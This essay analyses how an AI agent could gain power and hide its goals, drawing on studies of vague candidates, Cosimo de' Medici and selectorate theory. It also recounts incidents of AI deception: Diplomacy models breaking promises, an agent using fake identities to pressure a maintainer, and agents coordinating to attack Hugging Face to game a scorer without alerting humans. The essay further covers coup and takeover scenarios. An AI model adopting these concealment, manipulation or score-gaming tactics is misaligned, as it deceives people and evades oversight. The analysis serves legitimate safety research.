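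Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, surveyed 1,001 American adults online in August 2007. Respondents first placed their own view on government services, such as health and education, on a seven-point scale from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between pairs of imaginary candidates. One candidate in each pair took an exact position on the scale, while the other took a vague one covering three points, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much. Half of the respondents saw the candidates labelled as a Democrat and a Republican, and the rest saw them identified only by letters.

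If all seven positions were equally likely initially, an honest candidate who named one would reveal log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and one who narrowed it down to three would reveal log₂(7/3), or about 1.2 bits. The vague candidates therefore withheld more than half of the information, and on average people were as likely to choose them as the candidates who named one position.

Voters' choices depended heavily on where the candidates stood. Voters midway between the exact candidate and the centre of the vague candidate's range chose the vague one more than 60 percent of the time, with or without party labels. When the exact candidate stood at the centre of that range and neither candidate had a party label, only 32 percent of choices went to the vague one. Vagueness was then the only real difference between the candidates, and most people seem to have disliked it. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest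 that this presentation may have sounded like a criticism of the vague candidate.

They also compared how the same people chose when the vague candidate was replaced by one who took an exact position at the centre of the range. Being vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 points with them, but both gains were small enough that the true effect could be about zero.

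The results for people's own parties are more useful for understanding how an agent might hide its goal. When people guessed where a vague candidate from their own party stood, they placed the candidate 0.32 points closer to their own view than the centre of the range. They showed no clear bias against vague candidates from the other party. Being vague gained candidates about five points among members of their own party and had no net effect among members of the other. However, the gain rests on very few people, since only seven of 114 comparisons moved towards the vague candidate and one moved away.

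People who feel that someone is on their side may therefore fill the gaps with what they want to hear. If the medical adviser said only that it had "plans to improve the islands' links with the outside world", patients who liked the adviser might imagine an air ambulance.

Other studies disagree about whether vagueness helps candidates. *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which candidates often chose ambiguous platforms and won notable support with them. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas ran a survey experiment about Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare during the 2020 presidential race. The ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two of her main Democratic rivals, and among some people it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. Cahill studied elections to the US House of Representatives and concludes that candidates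 do better to be clear and consistent.

Together these results suggest that moderate vagueness often loses little support, but not that it reliably wins people over. Tomz and Van Houweling tested one issue, and their vague candidates usually made it clear whether they wanted more services or fewer. They warn that voters might reject someone who was completely vague. Opponents can also draw attention to vagueness, as Walter Mondale did in 1984 when he asked his rival Gary Hart, "Where's the beef?" Voters also have to choose between the candidates on offer or stay at home, whereas a shareholder who gets a vague answer from her medical adviser can just keep her vote.

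### Cosimo de' Medici and robust action

Cosimo de' Medici (1389–1464) gained great influence while hardly anyone could tell what he wanted. He took control of the Florentine state in 1434 and founded a dynasty that dominated the city for three centuries. Yet he held public office only for short periods and rarely gave a public speech. People who begged him for help might leave with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that". When one leading citizen asked him to speak more clearly, Cosimo told the man to learn his language.

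Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, tried to explain how Cosimo de' Medici could be so powerful and so hard to read. Among 215 families in Florence's political elite, they compared the supporters of the Medici with those of their opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs. People at the time saw the oligarchs as the party of the old, rich families, called patricians, and the Medici as the champions of the "new men", whose families had only recently gained the right to hold office.

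According to the records, however, the two parties were about equally rich, with a median family wealth of 20,874 florins on the Medici side and 21,053 on the oligarchs' side. The oligarchs had fewer new men, but most of the Medici's supporters were patricians too. Padgett and Ansell count a family as new if it first reached the city council in 1343 or later, and by that definition 26 of the 42 Medici families were old.

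To find out what held this mixture together, they mapped nine kinds of ties among 92 of the families, drawing mainly on a book by the historian Dale Kent. The ties were marriage, trade, partnerships, jobs at a bank, property, loans, patronage, friendship and putting up money to guarantee an exile's good behaviour.

The oligarchs had intermarried so often that their families formed a dense web. The Medici party looked more like a wheel with the Medici at the hub. Most of their supporters had few ties to one another, or to the rest of the elite, except through the Medici. The Medici's in-laws had married into a median of only two other families in the data, compared with about five or six for the in-laws of leading oligarchs.

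The Medici also kept different kinds of supporters apart. They married patricians, mostly from other parts of the city, and did business with new men, mostly from their own. Only 14 percent of their marriages were within their home quarter, compared with 59 percent of their economic ties. With one exception, they did not do business with the supporters they married. The patricians and the new men despised each other and seldom met, so they had little chance to compare what they knew about the Medici and little reason to believe each other.

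This let the two groups draw opposite conclusions. Using the numbers from the shipping example again, suppose that a family that wants to raise up the new men will court them with probability 0.8 and patricians with probability 0.1, and that a family that wants to restore the old order will do the reverse. A new man who knows only that the Medici do business with people like him should be 89 percent confident that they are on his side, and a patrician who knows only that they marry people like him should be equally confident that they are on his. Someone who sees both facts should multiply the odds by eight and then divide them by eight, which leaves them unchanged.

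A family with either of those two goals would court both groups only 8 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.1), so anyone who sees a family do this should wonder whether it wants power over the whole city. Adding a second set of allies can therefore make it more obvious that an agent wants power, while hiding what it wants that power for.

Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's way of operating "robust action". Such action makes sense from several points of view at once, so nobody can tie it to a single purpose and the person taking it keeps their options open. For example, during Florence's wars with Milan and Lucca, Cosimo put a large part of his bank's money into short-term loans to the state. The loans could look like public spirit, but they also earned him a brief public office and may have made him a profit, because the state paid high interest on emergency loans.

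Mostly, though, he responded to requests. People who wanted his help had to guess what would please him and offer it, so he could benefit without stating a preference. He told almost no false stories, so he had few to keep up. Even his reputation as the hero of the new men came mainly from his opponents, who meant it as an insult, and he did not deny it. The new men seem to have read too much into it. After he took power, the number of new families admitted to office peaked at about a quarter of the historical average.

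Cosimo's case is weaker evidence that an agent can hide its goal if he had no goal to hide. Padgett and Ansell think he did not plan to take over the state until very late, and that his opponents created much of his party for him. The city's wool workers revolted in 1378 and briefly took power. When the old elite regained control in 1382, it refused to marry into patrician families that had worked with the rebels, which left those families isolated and open to an alliance with the Medici. Then the wars of 1424–33 brought ruinous taxes. The oligarchs tried to shift more of the burden onto the new men and broke up the religious societies that the new men used to organise. The new men turned to powerful neighbours for protection, and the Medici were the only great family willing to give it. The first evidence that the Medici were coordinating to manipulate elections comes from 1427, after this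 process had begun.

If that is right, observers couldn't work out Cosimo's plan for the state partly because he didn't have one yet. An AI agent with a fixed final goal can keep its options open for a while, but eventually it has to do something that serves that goal better than other goals, just as Alice has to turn towards one corner. An agent that expects its goals to change is more like Cosimo, and might find his kind of influence especially useful because the agent wouldn't have committed itself to anyone's cause.

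There is also less evidence of what supporters believed than of whom they married. Padgett and Ansell infer from the shape of the network that patricians and new men read the Medici differently, and they ask us to imagine the patricians winking at each other over the charge that their in-laws favoured the new men. The 92 families include a higher proportion of active partisans than the elite as a whole. The study also follows one family that succeeded, and other families may have been just as hard to read and failed.

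An AI agent that talks to each of its followers in private would have a network like Cosimo's from the start. Keeping the followers apart might be harder for the agent than it was for Cosimo. His followers in Florence stayed apart mostly because they despised each other, but a patient and a shareholder today could find each other online and compare the agent's messages within minutes.

Cosimo de' Medici was hard to read, but this did not keep him safe. His opponents could see that he was powerful, and in 1433 they exiled him without needing to agree on what he wanted. His network of supporters, arranged like a wheel around the Medici, saved him. When the oligarch leader Rinaldo Albizzi called his allies to a square to seize the government by force, only some of them came, and they began to drift away after talking it over. The Medici's supporters gathered at once to defend the city hall,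 although Cosimo was still in Venice, and the city soon called him home.

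## What have AI agents shown so far about gaining and using influence?

Cosimo de' Medici's supporters defended him after years of marriages, loans and favours. AI agents have had much less time to build such ties, and most of the evidence about their influence comes from games, tests and a few incidents. An incident may show that an agent tried to influence others, or why they went along with it, without showing whether the same influence would have served a different aim.

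### Alliances in Diplomacy

Researchers often use the board game Diplomacy to study alliances, because it is hard to win without them. Seven players each command a European power before the First World War. All armies and fleets are equally strong, so a player usually needs help to take a defended territory. Players negotiate, then reveal their orders simultaneously. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that private talks don't bind anyone's later moves, so long-term trust can decide the game.

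In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI agent that negotiated in ordinary language and played the board game Diplomacy about as well as people do. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, not better communication. This suggests that its wins are weaker evidence of social skill than they first appear.

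Cicero learned to use the negotiations to its advantage. According to Zijlstra, an observer whose comments appear in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), lies work only if a player tells them sparingly, because each one makes the other player less trusting. Suppose an ally's help is worth one point a turn, and a betrayal gains four points but ends the help. Betraying the ally with ten turns left would lose the agent six points overall, but with three turns left it would gain one. If the agent's goal changed so that it no longer needed the ally, it would lose nothing by betraying the ally at any time.

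A player can also commit to an ally without saying anything. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of the game without negotiation. When playing Germany, usually a land power, it relied mainly on its navy early on. One player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* still won't copy the full opening, because it depends entirely on one alliance. Germany's fleets are a little like Fisher Body's factory, which was expanded to serve a single customer.

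Duffy and colleagues studied how ordinary language models play without special training. They tracked the promises of four models, each of which played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, about 35 percent, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, about 51 percent.

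| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four models kept promises to leave someone alone more often than promises to help. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Kimi K2 offered more joint attacks than the others, but this explains little of its poor record. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash but broken each kind at its own actual rate, it would still have broken about 48 percent.

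Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes. The models often wrote invalid support orders, and the second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, even if the model had tried to give the support it promised. The judging was also imperfect, since repeated checks of 50 messages agreed only 84 percent of the time.

The models sought influence, which came mostly from their ability to help or harm their neighbours. A player that wins an ally's trust and then attacks has used that trust for something the ally would have opposed, which is a small-scale example of hidden transfer. But the player's final goal is always to win, and every other player knows that.

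Being well liked may also be a disadvantage. Relations between players generally got worse as one player's army grew, but OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army. Kimi K2 scored almost as well but was much less popular. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies, so they ran the same games without negotiation. o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation and by 0.65 with it. The wider gap fits their suspicion, though Kimi K2 may simply have gained more from negotiating.

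In another experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six players who all considered it an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, although lies succeeded only 11 percent of the time. Mistral Small, a small model, played all six opponents, so other models might respond differently.

### What happens to trust after a betrayal

Language models don't seem to respond to betrayal consistently. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that models playing Diplomacy often kept to simple communication patterns instead of changing course after a betrayal or a new alliance. OpenAI's o1, a strong planner, ended up with much less territory when the rules allowed negotiation. Yet in a 2023 experiment described in *When Agents Lie* (2026), GPT-4 played a simple game repeatedly and stopped cooperating for good after the other player betrayed it once.

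The difference may come from how easy the betrayal was to see. In the simple game, each player has only two possible moves, so a hostile move is obvious. In Diplomacy, a model has to connect a promise in one message with one of many orders several steps later. If models miss such connections, an agent could deceive them more often than Zijlstra's advice suggests, but it couldn't count on doing the same to people.

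*When Agents Lie* studies repeated games in which the players choose what to promise. Each model also has a private planning stage, which lets the researchers tell whether it already planned to break a promise when it made it. This matters when an agent's aim might change, because an agent that promises honestly and then changes its mind would leave the same public record as one that lied.

Models also bluff when they have little to offer. In *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models fought a war game and could send each other non-binding messages. Near the end, 28 percent of the losing side's messages contained threats it couldn't carry out. Models announced 41 percent of their tank production but only 14 percent of their work on missile silos. They may have been hiding the silos, or may just have forgotten to mention them.

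### An agent presses a maintainer

Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils for two years, then used the trust this earned to add malicious code. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into another public software project, but it relied on invented supporters and the episode lasted a few days.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, gave agents a computer security exercise to solve. It deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

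That agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When another user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent claimed to have included it by accident. According to The Record, a news site, the agent then arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look like independent opinions.

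The agent clearly sought influence over one person and one decision. The maintainer didn't depend on it and had no reason to trust it, so it could rely only on the appearance that other people approved. In Dahl's terms, its power was zero, because the maintainer would have refused the code anyway. Lasse Collin, who faced similar pressure, at least had Jia Tan's good work as a reason for trust.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task, so the attempt had no other aim. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or approach the maintainers. The attempt still supports the claim that agents will seek people's cooperation when it would help them.

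It is unclear how far this applies elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was a fictional character in the exercise, it might behave differently toward someone it knew was real.

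AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

### Seven hundred agents join an attack

Agents cooperated on a much larger scale in an OpenAI test the same month. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

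Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. One agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents were posting on the same message board. Many had the same problem, so they began working together on ways to get a passing score without solving the task. They incorrectly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they became interested in Hugging Face because they thought they might learn how the scorer worked from its private data.

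At first only about 20 percent of the agents on the board took part in the attack. Then one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files, another confirmed it, and within hours more than 90 percent had joined. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is lower because the 1,200 includes agents that weren't active at the time.

METR used AI systems to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

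| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Another agent had assigned it the work | 25 |
| To help its peers or the group | 21 |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) own summary of the findings, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason. A shared task therefore explains most of the cooperation. The agents needed little persuasion to join something that each expected to help with its own work. News that the attack was possible changed their behaviour so quickly, and this is closest to the base of power that Raven called information.

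But a shared task doesn't explain everything, because some agents took risks that could only help others. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents that were about to run out of time and urging them to try experiments that might ruin the recruited agents' scores. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. A recruiter told it that its score was already spoiled, that the results could save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. In its private reasoning, the agent mentioned fairness and its earlier promise, and it seems to have decided to go ahead. The promise appears to have influenced its decision, as Hawley's account of trust would suggest, though the agent also thought it had little left to lose.

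Agents also relied on what other agents told them, which became a problem on 13 July when one accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents then adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. Even so, one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

No agent had official authority over the others, but some gained influence. One coordinator took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and it had far more time left to work. METR estimates that it sent about 20 percent of all assignments on 9 July. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5 percent, and other agents were directing the attack, including one that had made an important breakthrough. The coordinator was also less active by then, so we can't tell how much influence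 it would have kept had it stayed active.

Agents also accepted some limits from one another. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the email, which it considered manipulation of a real person, and the first agent gave up the plan. Both were using systems without permission. The veto worked partly because the agents had a convention of asking for objections, but not every agent respected it. One allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, got none, and went ahead.

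Most agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were "doing it", and continued. At least one other refused to join, but none tried to alert a human.

The board's members moved from one project to another with little loss of support, but each project served the same aim of getting a passing score. No agent is known to have used the board for an aim that the others didn't share. Most of the agents were copies of one model, which may have helped them understand and rely on one another. METR also used AI systems for much of its analysis and warns that they were often unreliable.

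### Attachment to GPT-4o

OpenAI's model GPT-4o gained influence, though there is no evidence that it sought any. In August 2025, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some preferred the way GPT-4o wrote, while others said they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again.

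Users' attachment to GPT-4o probably came in part from how OpenAI trained it. Earlier that year, the company had withdrawn an update that made the model flatter and agree with people too much, and said that training on users' ratings may have contributed. A system trained to produce answers people like can win their affection without planning to.

Emerson's theory of dependence explains why the users cared so much. OpenAI offered them a newer model in the same app, but people attached to GPT-4o didn't accept it as a substitute. GPT-4o's influence had a large domain but a narrow scope, because the protests were about keeping access to the model. They don't show that the same people would have voted for a candidate or bought shares because GPT-4o suggested it. In Barry's terms, GPT-4o was lucky rather than powerful, since its users got it back without any known effort on its part.

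The influence also didn't last. At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Some of those users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The remaining users may have been as attached as ever, but there were far fewer of them, and OpenAI had less to lose by disappointing them.

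An agent that wanted to use such attachment would have to ask users for something else, and nobody knows how they would respond. French and Raven's account suggests that it could give an agent influence on many subjects, but a request to vote a certain way might remind users that the agent they saw as a friend had purposes of its own.

### Authority on loan

AI systems can also direct people who feel no attachment to them. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some advanced AI systems have become centres of power alongside people, states and businesses. They point out that AI systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement. They distinguish economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people tell about what they know), authoritative and physical power.

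Their argument is about what these systems do in practice, whether or not anyone believes the systems are entitled to do it. A bank's loan system can turn a customer down because the bank has adopted its decisions. The customer may accept the bank's right to decide without believing the software has any such right, and the bank can replace the software the next day. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) similarly write in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that machine outputs gain authority through delegation and organisational rules.

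If the loan system acquired a new aim, its authority would still cover only loans, just as the tax inspector's authority covers only tax returns. But the system might keep that authority even after customers lost confidence in it, as long as the bank still had confidence in it.

People may also respond differently once they know they are dealing with a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. The researchers told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and misled others. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when their partners knew they were bots.

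The influence therefore depended partly on a false belief, even though the bots behaved well. An agent in that position would lose some of its influence when people found out what it was, even if they learned nothing new about its goal. But the experiment is several years old, and people who now talk to AI systems every day might respond differently.

Yasseri and colleagues also suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. If so, Coleman's credit slips would be worth less to an AI agent than to a person. Even if the medical adviser helped a million patients, most of them might feel they owed it nothing because they see helping patients as its purpose.

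### Changing the goal partway

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that gave an agent allies, changed its final goal, and then measured how much of the allies' help it kept. OpenAI's agents were still trying to get a passing score when they attacked Hugging Face, AISI's agent was still trying to solve its exercise when it approached the maintainer, and Duffy and colleagues' models played to win throughout. These cases can show where the agents' influence came from, but can only suggest how well it would transfer to a new goal.

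Duffy and colleagues developed a method that could help fill this gap. They save a game at an important moment and replay one phase between 30 and 120 times, changing one condition at a time. This takes about an eightieth as much computation as playing the same number of full games. Researchers could save a game in which France has two firm allies, then replay the next phase with France trying either to win or to help Italy win. The difference in how often the allies did what France asked would show how much of its influence survived the change of goal.

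In some replays, the researchers could tell the allies about France's new goal, which would separate open transfer from hidden transfer. They could also measure goal exposure by asking the other players to guess the goal from France's messages and moves.

Diplomacy is not ideal for this because its players already expect any ally to betray them eventually. Learning that France had a different goal might even reassure some of them. A better game would give the players different goals from the start and let them help one another without losing anything, as the medical adviser's patients could before it became interested in ships.

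## Could an AI agent do without people's cooperation?

An agent whose goal changes has less reason to care which allies it keeps if it can do the work itself. Suppose the medical adviser can run ten thousand copies of itself on rented computers, and the copies can trade, write software and steer ships. It might then get its shipping company without asking any patients for help. Emerson's theory of dependence supports this, because people's power over the agent shrinks as the agent finds other ways to get what they provide. If compute can replace the people whose cooperation an agent now needs to gain power, it hardly matters that influence carries over poorly from one goal to another, because the agent could instead gather compute, which is useful for most goals.

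### Why rulers need supporters

Even a dictator needs people to collect taxes, guard the palace and arrest his opponents, and any of them may refuse. Selectorate theory, which explains how leaders stay in power, starts from this fact. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define the selectorate as the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. According to lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023), this coalition is a majority or plurality of the voters in a democracy, while it may be the party's central committee in a one-party state or a few generals and colonels in a military regime.

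A simple version of the theory shows why coalition size matters. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend and needs the support of 1,000 of the selectorate's million members. A challenger could promise to divide the whole sum among 1,000 supporters of his own, giving each $100,000. But he could choose them from anyone in the selectorate, so each of the leader's current supporters has only a one in a thousand chance of being chosen. The promise is worth $100 on average to each of them, and the leader can keep their loyalty by paying each slightly more than that.

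| Supporters needed | Challenger's offer to each | Chance of a place | Average value of the offer | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 0.1% | $100 | $99.9 million |
| 500,000 | $200 | 50% | $100 | $50 million |

A leader can keep about *R*(1 − *W*/*S*), where *R* is the revenue, *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *S* is the size of the selectorate. A leader who needs half a million supporters also has a reason to spend on things that benefit everyone, such as clean water, because that is cheaper than paying each supporter separately.

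The supporters in this model care only about what they receive, so their support would transfer well to a new aim, like the signatures of the four landowners the agent paid in the earlier example. Real supporters are harder to replace and may have their own opinions. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of a small coalition often have independent sources of power, so they need not lose everything when the leader falls. Gallagher and Hanson, in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the theory's main concepts are useful in autocracies without effective rules for changing leaders. But the argument about AI requires only that leaders depend on some people who could withdraw their support.

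### Replacing the supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this dependence. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power illegally needed many soldiers and officials to go along with it, and some of them usually wouldn't. With advanced enough AI, a small group or even one person might manage without them, including in an established democracy. Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways this could happen:

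- A head of state or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone at an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. The army might test them, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and they would later take part in a coup.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers.

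Soldiers obey without question only the orders that fall within what Barnard called their zone of indifference, and an order to close parliament is probably outside it. An AI system built to obey one person might have no such limit. The winning coalition could then shrink towards zero, and the leader could change aims without losing anyone's support.

Most of this argument concerns people who use AI to take power, and they would still depend on the AI. A commenter on the *AI-enabled coups* post points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time. Instead of an army that might refuse orders, they would depend on an AI system that might have a goal of its own. That dependence would give the system power over them in Emerson's sense. The system itself could do without human supporters only if it needed nothing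 that people control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without a coup, and without any AI system seeking power. They think governments and economies serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because neither can work without human labour. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and officials, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems did most of the work, paid for the state through taxes on their profits and staffed its security forces, the state would lose these reasons to care what people want.

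One precedent is the rentier state, which depends less on its citizens because it lives on income such as oil revenue. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that when leaders faced a threat of revolution, governments with income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without it tended to provide more public goods and become more democratic. AI labour could be another source of such income. Smith (2023) describes a related prediction of the theory, that leaders enlarge their winning coalition when revolution is the main threat and shrink it when they mainly fear a coup. If AI surveillance could detect and stop unrest early, as Kulveit and colleagues think it might, leaders would have less reason to share power.

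This would also reduce the value of influence over people. A million patients' trust is useful to an agent because the patients vote, work, spend money and own things. If their votes and work mattered less, their trust would be worth less for almost any goal, though its value would still depend on the goal. An agent would then have less reason to seek influence.

The oil states are an imperfect precedent, since even the richest need human soldiers and engineers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who noticed they were losing influence might interrupt it, for example by voting for laws that reserve certain jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to oppose such laws.

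### Copies as allies

An agent that can't yet replace everyone might still replace many of its allies with copies of itself, whose trust it would not have to spend years earning. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of one model, and they organised themselves within days.

However, copies can provide work but not ownership or legal authority. In the landowner example, ten thousand copies would own none of the land. They could earn money to buy it, persuade the owners to sell, or forge the papers, but they couldn't legally sign as the owners. Force might make signatures unnecessary, so the argument about coups depends heavily on who controls the weapons.

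Copies also don't necessarily share a goal, even if they start out identical. Two copies that both want the town to have a clinic share a goal, but if each wants its own task to get a passing score, they may compete. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent tried to delay when a recruiter asked it to risk its score for others.

A change of goal can also divide an agent's copies. Suppose the medical adviser has a hundred copies running clinics, and one of them comes to want a shipping company. The other 99 still care about health, so it has to win them over, much as it would have to win over patients. If the developer instead changes the model they run on, their goals may all change together, and they can go on cooperating. The transfer for existing copies could therefore be close to 0 or close to 1. Compute is more dependable, because an agent that controls it can shut down the old copies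 and start new ones that share its new goal.

Using many copies also carries the risk that one of them will tell a human about the plan. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them tells a human is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If they all reason alike and make the same choice, it is 99.9 percent. None of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to alert a human. This is consistent with copies tending to make the same choice, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often they do.

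### Persuading strangers

An agent that can persuade strangers may not need to keep its old followers either, because it can win new ones whenever its goal changes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

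In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of an AI chat about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraising canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win cash prizes. Many tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

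| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Listeners could hardly tell when someone was making things up, which would help an agent that wanted to hide its aim.

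The AI beat the human persuaders on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. This is good evidence that the skill of persuasion is useful for a wide range of goals, even when the influence it produces is not. The range of issues was limited, though, because the debaters had chosen ones they expected to argue well. The AI systems also had no stake in the outcome, and people might be harder to convince when the persuader has one, such as a shareholder who asks why a stranger wants her vote.

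In the fourth experiment, listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else. Those who had talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, gave about 7 pence more. The AI had influence in Dahl's sense because it changed what people did with real money.

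But a single donation tells us little about lasting influence. The money was a small bonus from the researchers, it went to a well-known charity, and giving it committed nobody to anything else. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the listeners another £1 and asked them again. They could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Attitudes faded too. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. (The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, as they had the main experiments.)

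If an agent needs a shareholder's vote tomorrow, it may not matter whether she changes her mind by next year. But an agent that needs harbour workers' help for ten years would have to keep persuading them, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect of persuasion last or grow.

The agent also has to get people to talk to it. The participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, whereas most people ignore long messages from strangers. Suppose one stranger in a hundred will talk for long enough, compared with half of the medical adviser's patients, and a conversation wins over one person in ten. Writing to a million strangers then gains 1,000 supporters, while writing to a million patients gains 50,000. The patients' trust gets them to listen even if they think the adviser knows nothing about shipping. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that the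 AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, such as doctors who message their patients. If patients trust the medical adviser as they would a doctor, a persuasive newcomer might struggle to win them away.

### What people would still control

An agent that relied on compute would still need chips, electricity, buildings and repairs. People make the chips, run the power stations and control access to the data centres. Courts can freeze a company's bank accounts, and officials can refuse it permission to build. The agent would need far fewer people than before but would depend much more on each of them.

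A small winning coalition helps a leader only if many people could replace its members. Suppose an agent needs 500 chip engineers and only 600 people in the world can do the job. Then *W*/*S* is 5/6, and by the formula above the agent keeps only a sixth of its revenue, even though its coalition is tiny. The engineers could also refuse to work for an aim they disliked. Such an agent would still face the problem of poor transfer, but only with a few hundred people.

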